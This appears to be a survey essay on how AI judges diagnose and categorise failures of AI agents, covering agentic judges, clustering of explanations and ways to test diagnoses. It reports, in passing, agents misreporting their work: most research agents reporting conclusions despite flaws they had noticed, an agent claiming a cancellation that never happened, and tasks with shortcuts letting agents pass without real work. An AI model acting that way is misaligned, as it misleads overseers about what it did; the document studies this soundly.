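Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied 800 runs in which agents carried out a research project, from the first hypothesis to a written report. Their judge is Claude Opus 5 working in the Claude Code harness, with a command line but no internet access. For each run, it receives:

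- the task and a description of its data
- the full log of the run
- the code and other files that the agent left behind
- where they exist, the source code of the scoring program and the scores it returned
- the correct answers withheld from the agent, which the judge can read but not change.

A serious mistake can be impossible to spot from the log alone. In one run, an agent measured the accuracy of a weather model and reported an error of 37.9 metres. Its code divided by the number of latitudes in the data (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240), which inflated the result by about 41%. The true figure was about 26.9 metres. The reported number looks normal, so a judge has to compare the code with the layout of the data to find the mistake.

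A designer may also withhold evidence from the judge. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a judge that looks for harm done by agents that operate a computer. In one condition, it can inspect the screens and files but not the agent's reasoning or code, so it can't simply accept the agent's account. A judge that looks for causes usually needs the reasoning too. In the date-parsing run, for example, the reasoning could show whether the agent noticed that its search results were incomplete.

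### Searching, checking and stopping

The logs in Fei and colleagues' study can exceed four million characters. The judge first uses a small program to produce a timeline and a history of each file, then opens the passages it needs. The Agent Debugger, a tool used in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), stores each message of a trajectory in its own file and lets the judge explore them with ordinary command-line tools. It also groups all attempts at the same task, so the judge can compare a failed run with a successful one. *SAFARI* also uses a loop of tool calls instead of loading the whole trace, because some traces no longer fit in any model's context window.

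In Wang and colleagues' method, a language model first reads the failed test's error message and suggests where the problem may lie. A filter then hides most of the tool output but keeps code changes and entries with words such as "fail" or "exception". The investigating agent can reopen any hidden entry. On a benchmark of 102 runs, this method found the exact decisive step in 11 more runs than the strongest alternative when the judge had a reference solution (10.8 percentage points), and in 22 more when it did not (21.6 points).

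The filter could still hide an important clue. In the date-parsing run, the note about the shortened search might not contain either of those words, and the investigator would then find the note only if it had another reason to unfold step 2.

Planning first can help a judge look beyond the obvious. In the harm study, the tools return no evidence until the judge has written a plan, although the judge can later follow up on things the plan did not mention. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes the next stage as testing several plausible explanations and discarding those the evidence contradicts.

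Fei and colleagues then require the judge to cite a log line, file name, code identifier or exact value for each problem it reports. A separate program rejects reports in which fewer than 85% of the problems have such a citation, and the judge has to try again. The citations make claims easier to check, but the judge can still cite the correct line and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Fei and colleagues normally limit the judge to 90 turns and 90 minutes per run, but allow up to three and a half hours when it needs to repeat long computations. Extra searching is not always worthwhile. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, it consistently improved results on the two benchmarks with the longest logs, but on shorter runs the judge's first answer already took most of the available evidence into account.

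### Investigating the date-parsing run

Suppose a judge receives the bug report, the trajectory, the repository before and after the run, and the hidden tests with their output. It could proceed as follows:

1. It starts with the failed test, which expected 3 April and got 4 March. The test calls `parse_date` in `src/utils/dates.py`, but the agent edited only `src/legacy/dates.py`.
2. It lists possible explanations. The agent's date logic could be wrong, the test could contradict the bug report, or the agent could have edited a function that the application doesn't use.
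3. It checks each one. The edited function returns 3 April, so the logic is correct. The bug report also asks for 3 April, so the test is fair. The judge then makes the same edit to the live function in a scratch copy of the repository, and the hidden tests pass.
4. It looks for the reason the agent chose the wrong file. The output at step 2 ends with a note that the harness cut it. The judge repeats the search without the limit, gets 64 matches instead of 50, and finds the live function among the 14 that were missing.
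5. It checks whether the agent could have found the right file anyway. The application's imports lead to the live function, and a comment at the top of the other file marks it as deprecated. The agent looked at neither.

The judge's report might read:

> The agent fixed a deprecated copy of `parse_date` that the application never calls. Its search had 64 matches, but the harness showed only 50 and left out the live function (step 2). The agent opened the deprecated copy without checking the application's imports (step 3), and its check used the same copy (step 5). The same edit in `src/utils/dates.py` passes the hidden tests.

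This explanation suggests two fixes. The harness developer could make the note state how many matches are missing and suggest a narrower search. The agent's instructions could tell it to check which file the application imports before it edits anything.

The experiment in step 3 shows that editing the wrong file made the tests fail, but not that the shortened search made the agent choose that file. To test that, someone would have to rerun the agent from step 2 with the full results.

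### Whether to blame the agent or the task

Jesse Hu, Pratyush Shukla and Ke Huang built AutoTriage, an agentic judge that decides whether a coding agent failed because of its own limitations or because of a task defect, such as an ambiguous specification or an unreliable test. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they tested three models at three levels of access, which makes nine configurations. The levels differ in what a judge could learn about the date-parsing run:

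| Access | What the judge could establish |
|---|---|
| Text only | The harness cut the search output, and the agent edited a file in a folder called `legacy` |
| Agent that can read files | There is a second copy of the function, and the application imports that one |
| Agent with a full sandbox, where it can run code | The same edit in the live copy passes the hidden tests |

The best configuration, GPT-5.2 Codex with a full sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833 against human labels, compared with 0.929 between the human annotators. Being able to run code helped some models more than others.

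These figures come from a workshop version that validates the human labels on one software engineering benchmark. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports human agreement above 0.84 on a sample of 158 from two benchmarks, and finds that task defects are much more common on one than on the other. It also reports that the judge reaches 90% of human agreement, which is the ratio of the two kappas (0.833 to 0.929), not the share of runs on which the judge and the annotators agreed.

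The weaker judges tended to blame the task for failures that were the agent's fault, writing plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for the cause. In the date-parsing run, such a judge might argue that the task was unfair because the bug report did not name the file and the search did not show it. Both facts are true, but the agent could still have found the file through the application's imports. A team that accepted this defence might remove a sound task from its benchmark or training data and never correct the agent's habit.

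A judge can also make the opposite mistake and blame the agent for a faulty task, as with the Harbor-Index judge, which had no category for task defects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the verifier and the environment before blaming the agent. One way is to rerun the same solution, changing only the agent, harness or environment, and see whether the failure remains. In the system it describes, the automated judge can collect evidence and propose whether the task or the agent was at fault, but it can't make the final decision.

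### Reading the files of 800 research runs

Fei and colleagues' judge works in two phases. In the first, it writes a report without a list of failure patterns to work from. The report has a section for each stage of the research and another for problems that span several stages. For each problem, the judge has to explain what the agent did, why that matters and the most charitable interpretation, and then cite its evidence.

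The judge also follows nine rules, based on mistakes in earlier rounds of annotation. For example, it must judge the agent's final code, not an abandoned draft, and it must describe real strengths as carefully as faults. It should rerun a calculation only if the result looks suspicious, reading can't settle the question and the check takes little compute. Under another rule, an agent gets no credit for admitting a flaw that it then leaves in place. This behavior was the most common pattern in the study. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical problem when reviewing its own work and reported its conclusion anyway.

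One example shows why the judge needs to see the files as well as the final status. An agent that had to train a model on heart ultrasound data started the training in the background and ended its turn, expecting the harness to wake it later. The session closed, which stopped the training, and the agent submitted no predictions. The status file still recorded a success because the software had shut down without an error, but the training log was empty. In its report, the judge praised the agent's careful speed tests and concluded that the run failed because the agent relied on the harness to wake it without checking that it would.

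In the second phase, a labelling pass assigns each problem to one of 45 patterns, or to none if nothing fits. The patterns belong to four broad root causes. Fei and colleagues compared the result with human labels on 50 runs, and did the same for a Claude Opus 5 judge that read only the transcript in a single call:

| | Single call | Agentic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, 45 patterns | 0.53 | 0.75 |
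| Kappa, four root causes | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Precision, 45 patterns | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall, 45 patterns | 63.5% | 80.7% |

The three human experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with each other after five rounds of refining the categories. This refinement used the same 50 runs, so the judge's agreement may be overstated, as with Harbor-Index. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual patterns, and they warn that labels about an agent's depth of reasoning are less reliable than labels based on files.

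They attribute the judge's higher recall to its access to the files. That is plausible, since many of these failures leave no sign in the transcript. But the agentic judge also had tools, detailed rules and a chance to try again, so the experiment can't show how much the files contributed. A fairer test would give the single-call judge the same rules and the most important files.

The rules may also lead the judge to report too many problems. It has to find 25 to 40 in most runs, and 16 to 20 even when a single fatal bug explains the failure. If the checking program rejects a report, the next version must contain at least five more problems. The final count averages almost 16 patterns per run, and some may be minor faults the judge included to meet the quota. Agreement with the experts may not reveal this, because the experts used the same rubric.

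### Agentic and free-form are separate choices

AutoTriage and Fei and colleagues' judge both investigate freely, but their published results are counts or scores based on set categories. All four combinations of the two choices exist:

| | Answer from a fixed list | Answer in the judge's own words |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The MAST judge | The one-sentence root causes that Harbor-Index's categories came from |
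| Investigation with tools | AutoTriage | The Agent Debugger's reports |

Fei and colleagues use both free-form explanations and fixed categories. Their judge writes a report, and the labelling pass then assigns categories. The report is not completely free-form, because the judge has to link each problem to a research stage and one of the four root causes.

For the date-parsing run, AutoTriage would be correct to find the agent at fault. The judge might have discovered the shortened search and the second copy of the function while reaching that verdict, but a developer who received only the verdict would learn about neither. A team that uses an agentic judge with fixed categories should therefore keep the judge's full report.

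The agreement figures, 0.833 for AutoTriage and 0.75 and 0.83 in Fei and colleagues' study, measure whether a judge chose the same category as people. They are evidence that investigation can improve labels, but they don't show how often the written explanations are true.

### Where tools help a judge

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, compared judges with and without tools on a simpler question, whether a long task on a desktop computer succeeded. People recorded themselves doing pairs of similar tasks. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, which produced runs that look complete but don't do what the instruction asks. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, colouring it and exporting it. The median run has 121 steps.

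One kind of judge received the whole run in a single call, while the other worked as an agent and chose which screenshots to open. The scores below are for the 528 hardest cases. Each score is the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Single call | With tools | Screenshots opened per run |
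|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 gained the most, and got better at both accepting successful runs and rejecting failed ones. Qwen 3.6 27B got worse mainly because it rejected more successful runs. Its accuracy on those runs fell from 93.8% to 75.3%, while its accuracy on failed runs rose by only four points. Gemma 4 31B hardly investigated, opening one screenshot on average when the prompt asked for at least one. Opening more screenshots is not enough, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the most and gained almost nothing.

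Lù and colleagues selected hard cases that three other open-weight models had often judged wrongly with tools, which could have put tool-using judges at a disadvantage. But the two most affected strong models show the same pattern on the easier cases. With tools, GPT-5.5 improved from 84.4% to 92.6%, and Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 96.0% to 93.6%.

A judge's score also depends on the harness around it. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% on the hard cases in Codex but 51.2% in OpenHands, with the same prompt. The single-call judges also received smaller screenshots, and some received them merged in groups of four. Lù and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show which part of the agentic setup helped or hurt.

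The judges were especially poor at identifying harmful side effects, such as a message posted to the wrong channel. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named the right kind of failure for 24.1% of side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. On the hard cases, it wrongly accepted only about 30 of the 301 failed runs. Even if all 30 involved side effects, it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107 runs that had them. Its main difficulty with side effects on these cases was therefore naming the kind of failure rather than noticing that the run had failed.

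Tools seem more useful when they give the judge new evidence. In AGENTHORIZON, tools only let the judge choose which parts of an existing recording to look at. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed agents' recorded actions to rebuild the final state of a database, file system or office document, which the judge could then inspect. In other tasks, the judge could search the web to check an agent's answer. Across these tasks, tools raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.13. The agentic judges still averaged only 0.72, though the two models tested, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, are well behind the current best. The large gain in Zhuge and colleagues' study also came from access to the files, but none of these experiments varied new evidence and selective reading separately.

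### What an investigation costs

Zhuge and colleagues' agentic judge cost $30.58, or about 19 cents per run if that covers all 165 runs. The single-call judge cost almost as much, $29.63, because it did not select what to read. The agentic judge took 118 minutes, while the single-call judge took 11. The three people took 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues valued at $1,297.50, or $15 an hour.

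The longer runs in AGENTHORIZON cost more. GPT-5.5 averaged $0.40 per run, Gemini 3.1 Pro $0.62 and Claude Opus 4.7 $0.66, so 1,000 runs would cost between $400 and $660. Smaller commercial models cost about $0.10 to $0.12 per run but were less accurate.

These prices are for deciding whether an agent succeeded or met a requirement. Finding the cause may take longer, especially if the judge has to rerun code. Fei and colleagues give time limits but no price. If every judge session used its normal 90 minutes, 800 runs would take 1,200 hours in total, or just over six days with eight sessions running at once.

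## Turning free-text explanations into countable patterns

A developer with a thousand reports on failed runs has to decide what to fix first. Microsoft advises teams to sort their agents' failures by root cause and calculate each type's share. If one type accounts for 80% or more, the team should address that type as a whole. Otherwise, it should keep fixing failures case by case. Microsoft sets the types in advance, such as faults in the evaluation or in the agent's configuration, but a team that starts from free-form reports has to find the types in the reports.

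### From reports to groups

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. A language model reduces each report to a short statement about the failure.
2. An embedding model turns each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Statements with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups statements whose embeddings lie close together. K-means divides them into a chosen number of groups, while HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and can leave outliers ungrouped.
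4. A language model reads a sample from each group and names the group.
5. The model, or a person, merges groups that differ only in wording.
6. Each run receives the name of its group, and a program counts the runs.

Shi and colleagues found candidate categories for Harbor-Index in much the same way, from one-sentence descriptions, before people defined and applied them.

The first step has a large influence on the result. A report on the date-parsing run could yield any of these statements:

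| Extracted statement | Runs it would probably join |
|---|---|
| The agent fixed date parsing in the wrong file | Other failures involving dates |
| The agent edited a function without checking that the application uses it | Other edits to unused code |
| The harness left the right file out of the search results | Other runs with shortened tool output |

All three are accurate, but only the second and third suggest a repair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the first upstream failure that materially changed the agent's path to success. This rule narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it.

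### Six descriptions of each run

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, applied this kind of procedure to more than 18,000 runs. Their agents attempted scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and could use specialist models built for them. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, described each run in free text along six dimensions: overall result, any root error, use of the specialist model, verification, planning and exploration, and quality of execution.

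The researchers clustered the descriptions separately for each dimension. The judge named the clusters from samples, then reviewed all the names in a dimension together and merged them into categories. Each dimension could have up to eight categories, and all of them ended up with fewer.

Separate dimensions make it possible to record more than one fault for the same run. For the date-parsing run, the root error could be the edit to an unused function, and the verification category could show that the agent tested only its own edit.

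The categories let the researchers compare runs under different conditions. They varied how firmly the prompt told the agent to check its work, from no instruction to an order not to submit without convincing verification. Across these prompts, the share of runs that checked the answer against a reference rose only from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters of runs checked only its format. When the agent had a tool that scored its current answer against the correct solution, the share of reference checks roughly tripled at every prompt level, though calls to the tool account for part of that rise. Still, the counts suggest that a developer should provide a better way to check answers before writing a firmer prompt, which no single report could have established.

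The judge also received facts about each run's score, so hindsight may have biased its descriptions. It might describe the same planning more harshly in a run that failed. Counts of concrete actions, such as a comparison with reference data, are less prone to this bias than judgments of quality.

### Agentic CLEAR

In *Agentic CLEAR*, Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer of IBM (2026) argue that handmade taxonomies such as MAST and TRAIL can't adapt to new domains, and that everyday developers need something that works on their own tasks with less manual work. Logging platforms record every step, but people still have to look for recurring problems themselves. The researchers built their tool to find these problems without a predefined list.

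A judge scores every model call and writes a critique of it, then does the same for the whole trace. It also writes criteria from the task description and checks whether the run met them. An earlier tool, CLEAR, groups and summarises the critiques for each component of the agent and for the whole system. It links each recurring issue to the steps or runs where it appeared.

These levels can locate a problem more precisely. For CUGA, an agent that carries out everyday tasks in apps, the system-level list included tasks that ended before the final step, such as a purchase without a checkout. The list for the component that divides up the task showed that this component had left the final step out of its plans.

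Yehudai and colleagues tested the tool on 1,129 traces from four benchmarks, and the issues it identified varied with the benchmark. With the same agent, model and judge, only four of the ten main issues for GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, were also among the ten for SWE-bench. GAIA's list included uncorroborated claims, and SWE-bench's included patches that could not be applied.

To test accuracy, they mapped the issues to the 12 TRAIL categories that concern reasoning and planning. They then compared the results with human labels on 117 traces:

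| Method | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses weighted by frequency | 0.288 | 0.342 |
| Always the four most common categories | 0.199 | 0.459 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, full matches only | 0.261 | 0.377 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with partial matches | 0.374 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5, full matches only | 0.368 | 0.467 |
| GPT-5, with partial matches | 0.459 | 0.497 |

Macro-F1 gives rare and common categories equal weight, while micro-F1 pools all the labels. A partial match is an issue that overlaps a TRAIL category but is broader or concerns a closely related problem.

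GPT-5's issues covered all 12 categories and clearly beat both baselines on macro-F1. On micro-F1, however, a rule that ignores the trace came within 0.04 of the best result. Yehudai and colleagues call the alignment strong, which is fair for the list of issues but overstates how well individual runs were sorted. Some of the disagreement may come from mapping issues to TRAIL categories, because an issue can be more specific than any of the categories.

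They also measured how well the judge's scores predict success, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is chance). GPT-5's score for the whole trace reached an AUC of 0.89 on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, but only 0.55 on airline customer service. In many customer-service tasks, the agent should refuse the request, but the judge's criteria were based on the request alone, so the judge rewarded agents for granting it. A judge that repeats this mistake will write similar critiques each time, and clustering could group them into a recurring "issue" that is really the judge's error.

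### Automating grounded theory

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the method that Cemri and colleagues followed by hand to build MAST. Its system, AutoTraceGT, uses language models for the grouping instead of a clustering algorithm. One model reads each run in segments and attaches short codes, each with the steps it refers to and a supporting quotation. A second groups the codes from a batch of 30 runs into categories. A third compares these categories with the existing codebook and decides whether to add, merge, split or flag each one. The process stops when additions make up less than 20% of the decisions in two consecutive batches.

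A log records every decision, so a reviewer can question any of them. In an analysis of coding runs, the category "edit application errors" began with nine examples and grew to 84 as the system merged later proposals, such as "misapplied edits", into it. Producing a complete codebook with GPT-5 mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91.

The abstract gives a recovery rate of 73–91% of the failure modes in human taxonomies "across six trajectory corpora". The figures actually come from three of the six, with 200 failed runs in total:

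| Collection | Failed runs | Human failure modes recovered | Recovered in a single pass | Runs whose human explanation fits a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 100 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 50 | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50 | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% |

In the single pass, the same model read as many runs as fit in its context window and wrote a list in one step. AutoTraceGT's advantage may be partly due to its longer lists, which had 13 to 20 categories, compared with 10 to 12 in the single-pass lists.

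The last column matters more for counting. On GAIA, the list recovered almost three quarters of the human failure modes, but for 42% of the runs, none of its categories covered the human explanation. GPT-5 decided what counted as a match. Two annotators who checked 100 of its decisions on pairs of categories agreed with it about as well as with each other and found it slightly too strict.

The human lists also had gaps. Seventeen AutoTraceGT categories had no human counterpart. Both annotators accepted all 17 as genuine behaviours and agreed that 14 were failures. One category describes an agent that announces a change of plan and then carries on as before.

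Genuine categories don't always distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a run's outcome from the categories present in its first half. AutoTraceGT's codebook gave better predictions than one from a simple prompt with all four models on coding tasks, but worse predictions with all four on customer service.

### Tools for production logs

After a team repairs a failure, it can count its failures again to check whether the repair worked. Google's Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA) analyses deployed agents' sessions, verifies that a failure pattern recurs and looks for the cause in a copy of the deployed source code, according to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026). In a replay of 32 sessions with changed prompts, the agent bypassed seat selection in two sessions, down from 15, and omitted dietary preferences in none,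 down from seven.

Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But if the developers wrote the new prompts with these same sessions in mind, the replay can't show how well the agent handles new requests. Fresh sessions would test that, and could also reveal whether the new prompts caused other failures.

Other tools offer similar views. Google Cloud's *Analyze evaluation results and failure clusters* describes a service that presents overall trends, groups of similar failures and individual traces. Docent, an open-source tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to find problems in traces. Dar (2026) says in *Taxi* that Docent also lets users query the traces, and that it clusters only the results, to make them easier to understand. Dar, who develops a competing tool, objects that such systems need a language model to read every run or a limited sample,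 which costs too much for large production logs.

Dar's own tool, Taxi, can group individual steps by embeddings or text patterns without having a language model read each one. One cluster contained searches that had returned nothing, and the shared cause turned out to be a faulty tool that silently treated valid search patterns as having no matches. The agents tried other approaches and often completed their tasks, so no single run looked like evidence of a bug.

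### Groups that follow the topic

Dar also used Taxi to sort the same steps in two ways. The steps came from four agents that had examined 2,737 warnings from security-scanning software and decided whether each was a real vulnerability. Their 10,515 runs contained 87,140 steps.

Text patterns matching particular words and tool calls divided the steps into 29 groups by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data flow or recovering from an error. Embeddings, applied separately to each type of tool call, produced 36 groups by what the code was about, such as SQL queries or redirects. Both groupings describe the steps accurately, but Dar notes that long blocks of code can make clustering difficult because much of the text is unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

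Grouping by topic can mislead someone looking for causes. Suppose the date-parsing run is grouped with one run that confused time zones and another that rejected leap years. Calling the group "date-handling errors" would suggest that the agent is bad at dates, although its date logic in the date-parsing run was correct.

Topics are still useful for finding where failures concentrate. All four agents judged certain warnings about front-end web code correctly only about a quarter of the time. All four also misjudged the same 574 warnings, and a search by file path showed that 265 of these came from a single repository. The code there looks exploitable, so the benchmark's labels may be wrong rather than the agents' judgments.

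Grouping runs by behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of a failure either. When agents disagreed about a warning, their investigations were almost as similar as when they agreed. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 read the same three files in the same order and reached opposite conclusions. Grouping by actions would put both runs together, although only one verdict could be right.

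One remedy is to remove the topic from the explanations before grouping them. In a separate analysis of the agents' mistakes, Dar masked paths, file names and programming languages, and told the system never to base a category on the type of vulnerability. The resulting 28 categories describe behaviour, such as repeating a call unchanged after it has failed. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise asked their judge for descriptions that would apply in any field. But removing too much detail can hide a real cause of failure, such as an agent misunderstanding dates.

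### Names based on a few examples

In Taxi's simplest method, a language model names each cluster from a small sample of runs near its centre, without seeing the other clusters. Suppose a fifth of the runs in a cluster have a different cause from the rest. A random sample of five would miss all of them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A sample from near the centre would probably miss them more often, because unusual runs tend to lie towards the edge. If the sample misses them, the cluster's name won't describe them, but they will still be counted under it, so the count will be too high.

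In Taxi's more careful method, an agent does this job. It reads examples from both the centre and the edge of each cluster, splits mixed clusters, merges duplicates, and names the clusters only after comparing them all.

Clusters can fit some runs poorly even when every run belongs to one. K-means puts each run into its nearest cluster, however far away that is. HDBSCAN can leave a run ungrouped, but Wiedmann and colleagues added such runs to the most similar cluster. Similarly, a judge's categories may fit poorly even if it hardly ever answers "other".

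### Whether a second analysis gives the same groups

A team that repeats the analysis with another model may get a different list. Yehudai and colleagues found that their two judges diagnosed the same behaviour differently. GPT-OSS-120B wrote short, general descriptions of issues, such as redundant searches, while GPT-5 wrote longer ones that more often concerned faulty logic or missing checks. A very specific description may never apply to another failure, but a very general one, such as "reasoning failure" in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, is too vague to guide a repair.

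Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that the codebooks are stable. They ran AutoTraceGT three times, on separate samples of runs, for each of 12 combinations of dataset and model. They then compared the codebooks' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Codebooks from the same combination had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with a median of 0.79 for codebooks from different combinations.

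But this measure compares the average embedding of each codebook, so two codebooks can score highly and still divide the runs differently. When Lu and colleagues changed the instruction to prefer merging, the system produced 26 categories instead of 20, yet the two codebooks had a similarity of 0.96. With Gemini 3 Flash on the same dataset, the median codebook had only 11 categories.

Two analyses could produce identical lists and still get different counts. The date-parsing run could fall under "edits unused code" in one analysis and "skips the project's tests" in the next. Researchers could test for this directly by sorting the same runs twice and checking how often two runs grouped together the first time are grouped together again. The adjusted Rand index measures this and, like kappa, corrects for chance. Lu and colleagues don't report such a test.

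### Categories after the explanations

To say that 120 runs failed for the same reason, somebody has to decide what counts as the same reason. Counting therefore still requires categories, but they are defined after the explanations are written and are based on the team's own runs.

A team that wants to track its progress also has to keep the list fixed for a while, because adding clusters, like adding categories to a codebook, can move runs out of existing ones. Taxi assigns new steps to the current published taxonomy, and any change to the categories creates a new version. Dar warns that an old taxonomy can force "a stale lens" onto new behaviour, so people need to check samples of the assignments, as they would with a codebook written in advance.

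Storing the explanations makes the list easier to change, because a team can regroup them by component or by possible repair without investigating every run again. But regrouping can't correct an explanation that gives the wrong cause.

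## Testing whether a free-form explanation is true

A team can check a category label against a person's label, but a new run has no reference explanation to check a free-form report against. A judge can therefore write a confident, detailed report that is wrong, as the weaker judges in AutoTriage did when they attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. Asking the same judge again only tests whether its answers are consistent.

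Researchers can better test an explanation by comparing it with a reference, planting a fault in a sound run, predicting where the agent will fail next, or changing the suspected cause and rerunning the agent.

### Matching a reference explanation

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, collected 1,821 runs from text games, simulated households, online shopping and similar tasks. They show a model a run and the steps where it went wrong, and ask for a one-sentence diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares that sentence with a reference diagnosis and gives it a score:

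- **2** if it describes the same root cause and the same mistake
- **1** if it identifies the right general area but misses the specific cause or the correct action
- **0** if it describes a different failure or is too vague to be informative.

The researchers halve these scores when they report them. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.75 and Qwen3-32B averaged 0.60.

This test measures agreement with the reference, so it needs the gold answer that free-form judging was supposed to avoid, as well as a second judge. Counting shared words would be a poor substitute, because two correct explanations can use different words. Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on shared words.

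Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each drafted reference diagnoses, and a human expert settled their conflicts over the most important failures. Before the expert's review, the two models' agreement on the type of failure ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64 across the six tasks. Because Claude helped write the references it later used for grading, its grades could favour explanations that resemble its own. The researchers don't report how well Claude's grades match human ones.

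Suppose the reference diagnosis for the date-parsing run is that the agent edited a deprecated copy without checking the application's imports. A report that attributes the failure to the shortened search output is also accurate, but it would probably score 1. Another report might match the reference's main point but add that the agent read and ignored the comment marking the file as deprecated. The agent never read that comment, because it read only the function, but the report could still score 2. The BenchTrace judge is given only the reference diagnosis and the report's diagnosis, so it can't check the added claim against the run.

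Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect something useful. The researchers showed agents a past failure and then placed them just before a similar one. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the new failure in 48.5% of the 363 cases where the underlying model had correctly detected, located and diagnosed the old one, and in 37.3% of the other cases. Where the model had found the right step but misdiagnosed the failure, the rate calculated from the published figures is only about 21%. A wrong explanation of the right step may be worse than none, though failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easier to avoid.

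### Planting a known fault

Researchers who put a fault into a run already know what went wrong. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-service desk. A scripted agent that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. A program then created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, each by making one change to a clean run and replaying it. One such change was to issue a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

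The obvious score is recall, but a judge that flags every run has perfect recall. Mohammadi therefore recommends paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Suppose a judge flags 40 of 50 faulty runs and 30 of their 50 clean originals. Its recall is 80%, but its paired discrimination is only 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. A second judge flags 25 of the faulty runs and one of the originals, so its recall is 50% and its paired discrimination is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. The second judge misses more faults, but its flags are much stronger evidence that a run is faulty.

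Mohammadi's results show how far the two scores can diverge:

| Judge | Recall | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, sees only the request and final reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.163 |
| 14B model, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.829 |
| 8B model, told to check every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.012 |

The paired scores cover only the 251 faults whose clean originals the judges also read, so they differ slightly from recall minus the false-alarm rate. The 8B model has the best recall but cannot distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

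Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged. A judge that sees only the request and the reply therefore receives the same text for the faulty run and the original, and cannot detect the fault. Its recall on these four kinds still ranged from 34% to 76%. Subtracting its overall false-alarm rate of 33% would still have left the judge with 43 points on the kind with the highest recall. The judge tended to flag conversations about refunds whether or not they contained a fault, so faults planted in refunds looked well detected. Comparing each faulty run with its original removes this effect, and the paired score for all four kinds is zero.

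Both models are small and much weaker than the current best, so their scores are poor evidence of how well today's judges perform. The weakness of recall, however, applies to any judge.

Paired discrimination, as Mohammadi uses it, measures whether a judge detects a fault, not whether it explains the fault correctly. The 14B model that checked every step flagged 257 faulty runs but named the wrong kind of fault in 74 of them. In another run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge checked all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and marked the run as fault-free with a stated confidence of 0.92.

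The same idea could test explanations. A grader would count how often the judge's report names the planted fault, then subtract how often the judge reports that fault in the clean original. A judge that lists missing checks in every report would therefore get no credit when a missing check is the planted fault.

A judge that catches most planted faults can still miss many natural ones. When Mohammadi let a model handle 60 conversations itself, a rule-based checker found problems in 13, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The natural sample is small, but the agent's own early stops were harder to spot because they often ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution.

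### Predicting the next failure

An explanation that identifies a real weakness should help predict other failures. Huang and colleagues built ProbeAgent on this idea. It takes the trigger named in an explanation and builds "sibling tasks", which keep the trigger but change the subject, data or output format. If an agent analysed a CSV file and stopped without saving its report, a sibling task might be to query a database and save the result as JSON. The same agent attempts the sibling task, and a language model checks whether it has made the same error.

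A faulty sibling task would make the test meaningless, so ProbeAgent checks each new task first. It confirms that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate reviewing agent then looks for missing instructions, leaked solutions and shortcuts. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the execution checks rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The most common defect, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In a manual check of 20 finished environments, six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

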